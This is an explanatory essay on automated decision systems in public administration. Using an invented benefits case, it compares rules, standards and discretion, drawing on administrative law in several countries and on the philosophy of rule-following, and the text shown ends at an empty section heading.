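# Rules, discretion and automated decisions about people

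## What is handed over when a system decides about a person

Public bodies and firms use software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, which visa applications get a closer look, and who gets a loan or a job interview. Software that produces or recommends such a decision is called an automated decision system. The term covers old and simple programs as well as new ones. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, Sales (2025) applies it both to machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to a computerised decision tree that leads an official through a decision in stages. Organisations often adopt these systems on the understanding that the software applies a rule and a person still exercises judgement. Whether anyone can divide the work that way depends on what it involves.

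Most of these decisions are record-based, meaning the decision maker works from a file, form, score or CV and has not observed the events. A police officer who stops a speeding car saw it speed, but a benefits officer learns that a claimant has started a new job only from a form or a payroll entry. Software can read the same entry, which is why record-based decisions are the easiest to hand over. An error in the record will mislead both the officer and the software. According to *Principles of Decision Making and Evidence*, the guidance for staff who decide claims at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), officials usually assume that a claimant's national insurance record is correct and refer the matter to the tax authority only if the record is disputed.

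### One invented rule, four steps

Suppose a benefits rule requires claimants to repay any excess benefit if they fail to report a change of income within 14 days, unless they had good reason. A claimant, Ruth, receives £130 a week. On 3 March she takes on extra hours, and the higher wage cuts her entitlement to £90. She reports the change on 24 March, 21 days later. She was in hospital from 5 to 18 March.

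Whoever decides Ruth's case has to establish the facts, decide which rule covers the case, apply the rule, and decide whether to depart from it. DWP similarly says that its decision makers consider all the evidence, apply the law to the facts and, where the legislation gives them discretion, use it reasonably and without bias.

Establishing the facts means finding out when Ruth's income changed and when she reported it. An officer reads the form and the payroll record, and can telephone her if the dates look odd. She may say that she rang on 12 March and nobody made a note, and the officer must then decide whether to believe her. DWP treats a relevant circumstance or occurrence as a fact if it is known, accepted or proved to be true, so accepting someone's word is part of establishing the facts. A program takes the dates from two fields. If the form has no field for a hospital stay, the stay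 does not affect the result. *When is automated decision making legitimate*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives a real case of this kind. A system assessed ill people for a state-provided caregiver, and its form had an entry for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee.

The next question is the rule's scope, meaning which cases it covers. Ruth's extra hours clearly count as "a change of income". A gift from her brother might fall outside the rule, as might February's wages if her employer paid them late, in March. An officer thinks about what the rule is for, or asks a colleague. With software, someone has already chosen which kinds of payment start the 14-day clock. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn, following the legal scholar Danielle Citron, that where a policy is vague, its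 programmers may fill the gap themselves and so take over the authority to make policy.

Applying the rule to Ruth is then arithmetic. Twenty-one days is more than 14, and three weeks at £40 makes £120. An officer and a program should reach the same figure, and the program will do so however many files it handles. Sales adds that when an agency makes a great many decisions, a system can check each one for consistency with all the earlier ones, which no official could do.

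That leaves the hospital stay. Ruth was still in hospital when the deadline fell on 17 March, but she then waited six days after her discharge. An officer can ask how ill she was in those six days and whether anyone had told her about the deadline. A program has to either pass the question to a person or apply a list of good reasons that somebody wrote before Ruth fell ill.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) applies a rule similar to the invented one to Supplemental Security Income, a payment to older and disabled people with little money. Under SSA's *Penalty Deductions*, the agency deducts a penalty if a recipient did not report a change on time, the change means that the agency must reduce, suspend or end the benefit, the recipient accepted a payment for the period in question, and there was no good cause for the delay. SSA's *Penalty period* sets the deadline at ten days after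 the end of the month in which the change happened. A computer could settle most of this from dates and payments, but good cause is harder to judge. Under SSA's *No penalty deduction if you have good cause for failure to report* (1994), the agency finds good cause where the failure was not wilful, and must take into account any physical, mental, educational or linguistic limitation. Staff instructions from SSA (2024) require people in field offices to investigate and evaluate good cause whenever a penalty may apply. The American exception is narrower than the invented one, since good cause lifts only the penalty and the agency may still ask for the overpayment back.

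### Rules, standards and discretion

A rule attaches a fixed result to facts that people can identify in advance. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a 65-mile-an-hour speed limit, which a driver breaks by going faster.

A standard is a legal test, such as "reasonable" or "good cause", whose content somebody fixes only when deciding a case. For example, the legislation for Employment and Support Allowance, a British benefit for people whose health limits their work, does not define "good cause" for missing a medical examination. When a claimant misses one, officials at the Department for Work and Pensions ask whether the facts would probably have led a reasonable person to act as the claimant did.

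Discretion is the authority to choose among several lawful outcomes in a case. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (McCann, 2023) gives the example of the Fish Inspection Act of Newfoundland and Labrador, under which the minister may refuse a licence without giving any reason.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, and adjudicators decide the content of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret, both for people deciding how to behave and for the adjudicator who later judges them. A programmer needs the content beforehand. If the benefits office codes "good reason" as "a hospital stay of at least three nights", it replaces a standard with a rule. That rule will wrongly excuse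 a patient who had a telephone and time to use it, and wrongly refuse a claimant who spent the fortnight at home nursing a dying parent.

Standards and discretion are easy to confuse because both require judgement. The words "unless there was good reason" give Ruth's officer a standard to apply. If her reason is good, she keeps the money, and the officer has no further choice. If the rule instead read "the office may waive repayment", the officer could accept her reason and still choose whether to waive repayment. McCann draws the line differently. Under Vancouver's dog law, the city must license the dog of any owner who sends the details and the fee, but he thinks finding that a dog has a known propensity to attack without provocation requires discretion and expertise. Under the definitions above, that finding involves applying a standard, not exercising discretion.

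German law distinguishes discretion from judgement and does not allow either to be fully automated. Section 35a of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, the country's administrative procedure act (online copy at lexmea), permits a fully automated administrative act only where a legal provision allows it and the office has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of judgement in assessing the case (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). A German version of Ruth's case would need a person if the office had either. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) write in *Germany*, a chapter on automated administrative decisions, that technology lets officials concentrate on atypical cases and on tasks that need judgement and empathy.

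Sales explains that under English law an official with a discretionary power should consider individual circumstances and be prepared to depart from policy where appropriate. An official who follows a policy blindly "fetters" the discretion and may act unlawfully. McCann likewise describes discretion as reasoned decision-making that attends to the relevant factors in a particular person's circumstances. He infers that an algorithm never exercises discretion, even when its outputs vary unpredictably, because unpredictability is not reasoning. The discretion lies with the people who decide to use an algorithm, those who choose and design it, the front-line staff who shape its input, and whoever acts on its output. In Ruth's case, the person who decided which payments start the clock affected her result at least as much as the officer who signs the letter.

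### Where the decision rule comes from

In a coded-rule system, people have written the conditions and outcomes explicitly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat this as one of three forms of automation, giving as examples benefits software that follows an existing policy and a recruitment program that rejects applicants who lack a minimum qualification. Anyone who can read the code can find the rule. The rule may still differ from the policy because a programmer made a mistake or made a choice that the policy left open.

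A learned score is a number that predicts an outcome, produced by a model fitted to past cases. The other two forms of automation both produce such scores but differ in what the model predicts. In one, it predicts what a human decision maker would have done, as when essay-marking software learns from teachers' grades. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes an early case from the 1980s. A British medical school built a program to sort applications and trained it on files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so.

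In the other form, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimization, developers choose a measurable target for the system to predict, such as whether a borrower repays, instead of having it copy human decisions. The data then determine which characteristics count and how heavily. The policy argument is then about which target to choose. A college that admits students by predicted grades treats grades as a measure of everything it wants from them, and leaves out need and unusual experience unless someone builds them into the target.

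Either kind of score could be used in Ruth's case. A model fitted to officers' past rulings would estimate how likely an officer is to excuse her. A model fitted to repayment histories would estimate how likely she is to pay back £120, which has no bearing on whether her reason was good. Either score becomes a decision only when somebody sets the level at which the office acts on it.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, gets its rule from both its training and the office's instruction. Developers train it on a very large body of text and then train it further to follow instructions. The office's instruction is in ordinary English and may simply be the rule itself, followed by Ruth's file. As with coded rules, the aim is to carry out an existing policy, but nobody has spelled out the conditions, and the meaning the model gives to "good reason" comes largely from its training.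 The model can process Ruth's own letter about the hospital, which fixed fields cannot hold. The office can read the instruction but has no written rule that leads from it to the answer, and changing the wording may change the result.

### Deciding, recommending and sorting

Any of these systems can have a larger or smaller part in the outcome. A system that decides would send Ruth a demand for £120 with no officer involved. British officials decide in the minister's name under a principle from a 1943 judgment, and Sales cautions against assuming that this principle extends to automated systems. For social security, however, Parliament expressly allowed automated decisions. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, a decision may be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". An article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, points out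 that Parliament passed the Act long before language models came into common use.

A system that recommends would show the officer "recover £120" and leave the decision to them. McCann imagines an animal charity whose software reads adoption forms and suggests that an employee approve, reject or look further. The employee checks what the software highlights, reads the rest of the form for signs that the suggestion is wrong, and follows it if there are none. McCann thinks this employee has exercised discretion. He doubts that staff would be exercising discretion if their agency set a pace they could meet only by relying on the tool. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that people may follow a computer's advice blindly, a tendency known as automation bias. The difference between deciding and recommending also matters legally, because data-protection law restricts decisions in which no person has a meaningful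 part.

A system that only sorts would put Ruth's file on a list because her payroll record and her reported income did not match, and an officer would then take all four steps. Sales suggests that, where an official holds a discretionary power, the law may allow AI only as this kind of aid, raising "red flags" for a person to examine. Sorting still affects people, though. Sales mentions a Home Office tool whose risk ratings significantly affected the outcomes of visa applications, and a DWP algorithm that determined which claims for universal credit, the main British working-age benefit, the department would investigate. Claimants the system doesn't flag may never hear from an investigator, and an officer who opens a flagged file starts with a reason for suspicion.

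There are five competing views on how much to hand over. Some people would automate the rules and leave discretion to humans. Others reply that applying a rule always takes judgement, so rules and discretion cannot be separated. A third group would hand over discretion as well. A fourth wants a person involved in every significant decision, and a fifth replies that human reviewers are a poor safeguard. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether anyone can settle the scope of a rule in advance, whether judges improve on a risk score when they depart from it, and whether caseworkers and recruiters notice a system's mistakes.

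## The case for automating the rule and leaving discretion to people

Software could handle the parts of a decision that a rule already settles, leaving the rest to an official. In Ruth's case, software would compare 21 days with 14 and work out the £120. The official would decide whether a hospital stay followed by six days at home was a good reason for reporting late.

The argument for this division starts with equal treatment. Two claimants with the same dates and wages should owe the same amount, and a coded rule gives them the same amount whichever office holds their files. Officers are less consistent since, as Sales notes, people sometimes decide on whim, even if only subconsciously. He adds that software can avoid this if nobody has built bias into its program or data. Software can also record every step, whereas an officer's note on Ruth's file might run to two lines. Sales expects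 a well-built system to leave an audit trail that helps the agency give reasons and helps reviewers see how it used its power.

Automation also saves money. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, reports that Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43 per cent after automating its public benefits, and that Texas expected to cut 60 per cent of its eligibility workers within two years. These savings come from employing fewer staff, but technology can free officials for atypical cases only if agencies keep those officials.

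A person who can be held to account still decides the open questions. If the officer rejects Ruth's excuse, Ruth or a tribunal can ask the officer why.

### Routine and novel decisions

Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations, supplied much of the vocabulary for this view in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). He called a decision "programmed" to the extent that it is repetitive and the organisation has a definite procedure for it. His examples include pricing ordinary orders and calculating the pay of employees who have been ill. A decision is "nonprogrammed" to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential, as Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day landings was. Simon borrowed the word "program" from computing, but the term also covers decisions a clerk makes by following a manual.

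Simon's two terms mark the ends of a scale, and a decision can move along it. The first time a claimant cites a hospital stay as a reason, benefits officials have to think about how to respond. If two hundred claimants cite one every year, the office will probably write a procedure, and officials will need to think much less about each case. Simon expected computers to take on many novel decisions too, as researchers learned to program rules of thumb. So his distinction helps an office find the work that is ready for software, but it gives no reason why officials should keep the rest. Supporters of the division have to find that reason in law or in the value of a person's judgement.

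### How many cases make a rule worthwhile

Kaplow explains why frequency matters so much. An office pays to draft a rule once and then saves a little every time somebody applies it. If D is the cost of drafting, c the cost of deciding one case and n the number of cases, the comparison is:

- cost of a rule = D(rule) + n × c(rule)
- cost of a standard = D(standard) + n × c(standard)

The rule becomes cheaper once n is greater than:

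(D(rule) − D(standard)) ÷ (c(standard) − c(rule))

In an invented example, drafting the standard "unless there was good reason" and its guidance costs £100,000, and each case takes £50 of an officer's time. Drafting a rule that lists the acceptable reasons in detail costs £600,000, but an officer can then check a case for £10. The rule costs £500,000 more to draft and saves £40 a case, so the two cost the same at 12,500 cases.

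Automating the rule means turning it into code and testing it, which in this example adds £300,000 to the drafting cost. Each case then costs £1.

| Cases (invented figures) | Standard, officers decide | Rule, officers apply | Rule, software applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | £350,000 | £650,000 | £905,000 |
| 12,500 | £725,000 | £725,000 | £912,500 |
| 50,000 | £2,600,000 | £1,100,000 | £950,000 |

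Above about 33,300 cases, software does better than officers applying the same rule. A small council might therefore do best with the standard and a national agency with software, even if both administer the same policy.

However, the cost of drafting tends to recur. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) notes that the Australian parliament amended the Social Security Act about once a month on average between 2013 and 2017. If each amendment required £10,000 of recoding and testing, a year's changes would use up the savings from about 2,450 cases, at £49 per case. Decisions left to officers also require new guidance after an amendment, but no recoding.

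The calculation also leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose the coded list gets four more cases in every hundred wrong than officers would, and each mistake costs £500 in appeals, corrections and hardship. That adds £20 a case, so the coded rule needs about 27,600 cases to become cheaper than the standard, instead of about 16,300. If mistakes added more than £49 a case, the coded rule would cost more at any caseload.

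A longer list might avoid some of the mistakes. Kaplow distinguishes when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed the law is, and software makes detailed rules easy to apply, since a program can check thirty conditions almost as quickly as three. But someone still has to think of the thirty conditions and code them correctly. Citron warns that the limits of programming languages may prevent programmers from capturing all the nuances of a complex rule.

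### Citron's test for what to automate

Citron bases the choice between automation and human discretion on the type of decision, partly because she distrusts calculations like this. She fears that automation gives rules "a huge, and often decisive, advantage" because of cost and convenience, whatever results they produce. A legal-services worker she cites said that information technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

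She argues that an agency that automates a policy has chosen to govern by rules, because software fixes an outcome in advance for each set of facts. In her view, an agency should make that choice only where rules suit the subject. Automation is preferable where consistency matters more than human discretion, where the risk of human bias is greater than the risk that people will trust the computer too much, and where the issue needs no judgement about the particular situation.

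People should make the decisions under policies that call for a standard. An agency can often identify these policies from the legal text. The words "decision maker may" are an explicit signal against automation. Vague terms that make an official weigh conflicting aims with no fixed weights are a less direct signal. Citron would also not automate policies that let people plead extenuating circumstances that a programmer could not foresee. Ruth's rule has such an exception, so on Citron's test the office should not automate the decision about her reason, even with 50,000 cases a year.

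One objection to keeping discretion is that it only exchanges a programmer's mistakes for an official's prejudice. Citron concedes much of this, since mistakes in code are likely to help some people and hurt others, while a prejudiced official will harm the same group repeatedly. She proposes software that lists the factors that matter and requires the official to type in the reasons for the decision and the weight given to each factor. The official still makes the decision, and a reviewer has a record to check.

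She does not assume that automated rules will be good either. Colorado's benefits system asked applicants for food stamps whether they were beggars, and a programming error seems to have imposed unlawful income and asset limits on breast cancer patients covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The system also kept no audit trail. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes other benefits systems that lacked one, which made it hard for people to find out why they had lost their money. Supporters of automation count the audit trail as an advantage, but a system has one only if somebody pays to build it.

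Citron would therefore require every system to record the facts and the rule behind each small decision, and the name of whoever entered and assessed the facts. Agencies would test the software on invented cases written by independent policy experts, both before launch and whenever the policy changed, and would publish the source code in most cases. She also suggests that agencies not automate policies that have never gone through public rulemaking, because the people affected have had no chance to comment on them.

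### Where national laws draw the line

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, restricts solely automated decisions regardless of the kind of power the office is using. Under some administrative laws, the limits on automation depend on the kind of power. The clearest example is Germany's section 35a, which bars full automation where the office has discretion or a margin of assessment.

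*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) illustrates the two German terms with a local health authority that inspects fruit sellers. If it finds rotten fruit, it must choose between closing the shop, fining the owner and publicising the matter in the local newspaper. That choice is discretion, so section 35a would leave it to a person. Deciding whether the fruit is "rotten" also takes judgement, but that alone may not be enough for section 35a to require a person. German courts usually decide for themselves what an open term means, and leave the office a margin of judgement only in particular fields, such as marking examinations. The German line is therefore looser than Citron's, since an office with statutory permission could automate some decisions that apply a standard.

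Covilla reports a different sort of criticism from German scholars. They object that the section excludes automation even where it would help officials analyse complicated facts, and that German law already accepted some decisions without human involvement, as when an office's silence counts as consent.

Finland also regulates automated decisions, and its test applies to the individual matter. Since May 2023 its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a matter automatically if the authority has assessed in advance that nothing in it calls for case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed whatever does. People must have written the processing rules beforehand, which excludes systems that learn their own. A private individual must normally be able to ask for a free review, and a person must decide it. Under this law an officer could rule on Ruth's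 hospital stay, enter the answer and let the software issue the demand.

In June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public bodies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. It accepted the law because the algorithm would apply rules and criteria that the responsible authority had defined in advance, and because the law included several safeguards. The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm, the person affected must be able to appeal, and whoever decides the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. The authority must also understand the algorithm well enough to explain to someone, in detail and intelligibly, how it dealt with their case. The Council therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval may not be the sole basis of a decision. Because this limit concerns who wrote the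 rule, the Council's reasoning would not rule out automating a discretionary power that an authority had turned into published criteria.

Australian courts faced the prior question of whether a computer-generated letter was a decision at all. According to *Decisions, decisions, decisions*, a note on the case by the law firm Sladen Legal, a taxpayer named Pintarich owed A$1.17 million and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer entered information into a computer template, which produced a letter dated 8 December 2014. The letter offered to accept a lump sum by a set date, and Pintarich took it to mean that the office had waived the interest. The office made a decision on the interest in May 2016, but it had no power to do so if the letter was already a decision.

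Pintarich lost. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts that the first judge found no sign that the officer had gone through the deliberation or analysis that a decision requires. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three appeal judges agreed. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and that the letter expressed a conclusion nobody had reached. Justice Kerr dissented, writing that complex decisions without human mental processes were "for better or worse, rapidly becoming unexceptional". The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018. A commentary from The Tax Institute (2018) complained that such legal niceties were practically no help in running a modern tax system.

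In this case the mental-process test protected the tax office, which was not held to its own letter, even though requiring a human mind might seem to protect citizens. Huggins argues that the legal idea of a decision assumes a human mind, while agencies often decide with little or no human input, and that such gaps limit what courts can review. Legislation can close part of this gap. Australian social security law, for example, treats the output of an approved computer program as the decision of the responsible official.

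### Passing the doubtful cases to a person

A common objection to all of these lines is that few statutes are free of discretion. McCann's example is Canada's Income War Tax Act of 1917. Any computer could follow its formula for the tax, but the formula included a "reasonable allowance" for depreciation, and the minister decided what was reasonable. McCann does find some decisions with no discretion in them, such as British Columbia's basic car insurance tariff and its lottery for moose hunting. An agency that automated only decisions like these would not save much.

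The usual reply is to divide the work within a statute. An official can settle the depreciation allowance, and software can then calculate the tax. Or software can decide the cases that need no judgement and send the others to an official. Finland's law permits both methods. German tax offices use the second under a separate code, which allows a fully automated assessment unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. The tax return has a field for anything the taxpayer thinks the form leaves out, and an official handles the return if the taxpayer fills it in. German social security law has a similar general test, so if Ruth lived in Germany, her case would fall under that test instead of section 35a.

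Referral costs less than one might expect. In the invented figures used earlier, mistakes raised the cost of the coded rule from £1 to £21 a case. Sending one case in ten to an officer at £50 adds £5 a case. If those referrals include every case the code would have got wrong, the total falls to £6, and the coded rule becomes cheaper than the standard at about 18,200 cases. If they include only half, the total is £16 and the coded rule becomes cheaper at about 23,500 cases. If they include none, the office spends the extra £5 a case without correcting any mistakes.

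Much therefore depends on whether the system refers the right cases, and it can refer only on facts in the record. Without a field for hospital stays, Ruth's file looks like that of anyone else who reported a week late. A comment box or the Finnish right of review helps only if she uses it. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts from averaged income data, left many people to disprove debts they did not owe. The office also decides how readily the system refers cases. Citron's worry about cost applies to that decision as much as to the choice of the rule, since an officer in the invented example costs fifty times as much as the software.

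Somebody must also tell the software what a doubtful case looks like, and that instruction is another rule. Philosophers who think that applying any rule takes judgement object that recognising Ruth's case as ordinary already requires the judgement that the office meant to leave to its officer.

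## The case that applying a rule always takes judgement

Dividing the work between software and an officer assumes that software can apply a rule without judgement. Some philosophers think nobody and nothing can apply a rule without it. To work out what Ruth owes, somebody must first judge whether her extra hours count as "a change of income", and on this view no further rule can replace that judgement.

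### The regress

Suppose Ruth's brother sends her £50, and the officer is not sure whether it counts as income. The office's guidance might contain a second rule that regular payments are income and occasional gifts are not. Her brother then sends £50 in three months out of four, and the officer has to decide whether that is regular. A third rule could define "regular" as three payments in any six months. But her brother pays the next £50 straight to her landlord, and the officer has to decide whether Ruth has received a payment at all. Each new rule settles one question but contains another word that the officer has to decide how to apply.

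The general argument runs as follows:

1. To apply a rule to a case, someone must settle that the case falls under the rule.
2. Suppose that only another rule can settle this.
3. Then someone must settle that the case falls under the other rule, which takes yet another rule, and so on without end.
4. In that case nobody could ever apply a rule.
5. People apply rules all the time, so the supposition in step 2 is false. At some point a person sees that a case falls under a rule without a further rule to tell them so.

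Immanuel Kant gave a short version of this argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defined judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. Logic cannot supply rules for this, he argued, because using those rules would again take judgement. He concluded that people can practise judgement but cannot be taught it as a set of instructions. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still apply them badly, because they lack natural judgement or have too little experience of actual cases. Kant thought examples were the best way to sharpen judgement, though he complained that people who rely on them tend to use rules as formulas.

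Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, raised the problem with an example from arithmetic, where a rule seems to leave nothing open. A teacher trains a pupil to keep adding two and tests him on numbers up to 1,000. Asked to go on, the pupil writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is doing the same as before. Showing him the earlier numbers again does not help, because they fit his understanding of the order, which was to add two up to 1,000, four up to 2,000 and so on, as well as they fit the teacher's. She may protest that she meant him to write 1,002 after 1,000. But she never thought about that step, or about the one from 1,866 to 1,868, and they disagree about what her order required at steps nobody had mentioned.

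This seems to lead to a paradox. With enough ingenuity, someone can interpret a rule so that any action agrees with it, and then nothing counts as following or breaking it. Wittgenstein thought the paradox rested on a misunderstanding. An interpretation only replaces one form of words with another, so it cannot connect a rule to an action. People follow a signpost because they have learned to react to signposts in certain ways, among other people who regularly use them. If pressed for reasons, they will eventually say "This is simply what I do" because they have no more reasons to give.

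Kant and Wittgenstein stop the regress differently. Kant held that every application of a rule is an act of judgement. Wittgenstein wrote that when he obeys a rule he does not choose, but obeys it "blindly". If judgement means weighing one consideration against another, most applications of a rule involve none on Wittgenstein's account. An officer who reads that Ruth took on extra hours does not deliberate about whether her income has changed. Applying a rule always takes judgement only if judgement includes the mere ability to recognise a case for what it is.

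### Vehicles in the park

Legal theorists have argued about the same problem using an example from Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

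Lawmakers cannot settle the unclear cases in a rule's penumbra in advance. Hart, in a passage quoted in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), gives two reasons: "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". A council that wants a quiet park may never have thought about battery-powered toy cars. Even if it had, it might not have decided how much quiet to give up for the children who drive them. Hart thought that a court facing such a case has to balance the competing interests.

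A programmer has to define "vehicle" in the code, and the obvious method is to list the features that the clear cases share. *Hart on Judicial Interpretation*, a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that if every past case involved something with four wheels that moved under its own power and normally ran on land, a decision maker who used those features as the test would ban large toy cars from the park and let helicopters land there. According to the notes, Hart replied that the legal realists, who stressed how little rules settle, exaggerated. A family car is clearly a vehicle even if it is unclear whether a helicopter is one.

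Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, doubted that even Hart's core of settled meaning was secure. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and some patriots want to mount a military truck there on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is hard to believe that the council meant to keep it out. Fuller held that nobody can tell what a rule covers without asking what it is for. His other example was a rule against sleeping in a railway station. At three in the morning, a passenger waiting for a delayed train nods off sitting upright. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Software that relied on a box marked "asleep" in the police report would fine the passenger and let the other man go.

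In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) defends the plain meaning of the words. Fuller's truck is a problem only because it is clearly a vehicle. The example therefore gives a reason to regret the rule's result, or to give someone the power to set it aside, but it does not make the result uncertain. Any rule is a generalisation and will cover some cases that do none of the harm its makers had in mind. Officials who ignored a rule whenever following it did not serve its purpose would be applying the purpose instead. The public would lose the benefit of having a rule, which is knowing the result in advance without guessing how an official will see the matter.

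The disagreement affects which parts of Ruth's case an office could automate. Suppose the deadline exists only so that the benefits office learns of changes quickly, and the office already knew about Ruth's change because her employer's payroll report had arrived on 10 March, two weeks before she reported it herself. On Schauer's view the rule still covers Ruth, so software can compare the dates and a person can then consider whether to excuse her. On Fuller's view the office has to consider the deadline's purpose to know whether the rule covers her at all, so it cannot settle that first and leave the question of departing from the rule until later. If the country's courts read statutes by their purpose, a program that only compares dates may get the law wrong as well as treat Ruth harshly.

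### Where the discretion goes

Hart and Fuller were thinking of judges who decide one case at a time. In a large agency, most questions about a rule's scope now come up while people are building the software. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that automation moves discretion from caseworkers to system designers. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) update the argument in *Automated Discretion* with evidence from the Netherlands.

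Until the 1980s, Dutch officials who met claimants in person decided most cases with few detailed rules and little outside supervision. Where there was no rule they followed custom, sometimes unfairly. Women students, for example, received smaller grants because officials assumed they could sew their own clothes. Later, officials mostly typed forms into a computer and checked the result. During the 1990s agencies automated the typing as well, and then claimants began to fill in the forms online. Bovens and Zouridis called the resulting organisation a "system-level bureaucracy", because the people at its core build and maintain the system and never see an individual case.

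Zouridis and his co-authors use "discretion" broadly enough to include a designer's choice of what counts as income. One such choice can decide a great many cases. In 2014 computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions, and they settle about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. The tax office then records each person's income in a national database, which other agencies use for their own means-tested schemes. Agencies reuse one another's data when the definitions match, and sometimes when they match only approximately. If Ruth lived in the Netherlands, someone at the tax office might therefore have decided what counted as her income without having her benefit in mind.

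Designers also decide which cases reach an official, and they don't always select the ones that lawyers would consider hard. Lawyers call a case easy if the facts fit straightforwardly under the rule. The Dutch tax office selects returns using rules that signal a risk of fraud. The child benefit agency passes cases to staff if it suspects fraud or if the case has an international element, such as a birth abroad. In international cases, the data are often missing or the law is too complicated or expensive to code. A claim with complete data and no sign of fraud can be decided without an official, even if it is doubtful whether the rule covers it.

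Zouridis and colleagues see gains in this, because decisions come faster and the prejudices of individual officials no longer affect who gets a benefit. But it is harder to empathise with people in unusual circumstances, and the rules have become hard to find. At both the tax office and the child benefit agency, the software had grown over many years, and even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process. This weakens one of the main arguments for coded rules, that people can read them.

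Zouridis and colleagues report, however, that other Dutch research, by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), found that front-line staff still had room to interpret rules and make choices after automation. In Jorna and Wagenaar's account, computers hide discretion more than they move it, because managers and lawyers who once talked to the staff now rely on reports and work instructions. The two accounts could both be true, of different agencies or of different parts of one agency. The 2020 chapter covers only large organisations that process standard decisions, not social workers or the police. Zouridis and colleagues also accept that in complicated areas of law, staff can still influence the outcome through what they enter, which an auditor who read only the code would miss.

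Legally, little has changed since caseworkers made the decisions, and ministers and senior managers still have to approve what the engineers propose. In practice the engineers have a good deal of freedom. At the agency that collects Dutch traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building, where they think up improvements for managers to accept or reject. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (Pasquale, 2019) considers a case in which a red-light camera triggers an unappealable fine, which comes automatically out of the driver's bank account. This looks like law without any human influence, but Pasquale argues that responsibility has only shifted to the people who wrote the code, and that they should have to explain the decisions.

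### What the regress leaves open

None of this makes officials better than software at applying rules. The regress applies to anyone who follows a rule, and Kant's examples of people misapplying their rules were doctors, judges and rulers. Ruth's officer, like a program, needs to recognise a change of income, and a longer manual will not give the officer that ability.

The claim that people have the missing ability and machines do not, because a machine has only its rules, is partly right about coded software. A program can compare 21 with 14 without first working out what "more than" means, as a trained clerk can, so the regress does not prevent it from running. But running does not make its answer correct. Wittgenstein observed that people talk as if all of a machine's future movements were already inside it, forgetting that its parts can bend, break or melt. If a fault made the benefits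 program turn three weeks at £40 into £210, the staff would call that a mistake, because they know how to multiply. The correct answer comes from a practice that people share, and the office needs someone who understands that practice well enough to notice when the program departs from it.

Systems that learn from examples are closer to Wittgenstein's pupil. Caputo compares a language model, which draws on patterns in its training data, with a judge who draws on earlier cases. Both can meet a new case where several ways of continuing the pattern fit the past equally well. Even if a model agrees with a benefits office's staff on all 1,000 old files in a test, it may have learned something other than what they meant by "good reason" that happens to give the same answers on those files. People can diverge in the same way, although shared upbringing and training make this rare in ordinary cases.

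In those ordinary cases, practice stops the regress, and it can do so for many cases at once. For example, a benefits office may have to decide whether February's wages, paid late in March, count as a change of income in March. Someone uses judgement, and perhaps asks a lawyer, to conclude that wages belong to the month in which the claimant earned them. For the next thousand claimants with late wages, an officer or a program only has to check a date. The regress argument therefore proves that someone must settle the scope of a rule, but not that they must settle it afresh for every claimant.

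The remaining cases are those nobody anticipated. An employer might pay for Ruth's extra hours in shopping vouchers, or record the payment as reimbursed expenses. An officer reading the file may or may not notice something odd. A program will classify the payment by its payroll code unless someone has written it to check further. Germany's ban on automating discretionary decisions would not apply, because whether vouchers are income is a question about what the rule covers. So an office that automates a rule needs people to decide what the rule covers as well as to handle exceptions, both when the office writes the code and as unfamiliar cases arrive. How much work this takes depends on how often such cases arrive and how easy they are to spot.

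### Whether it matters that a person applies the rule

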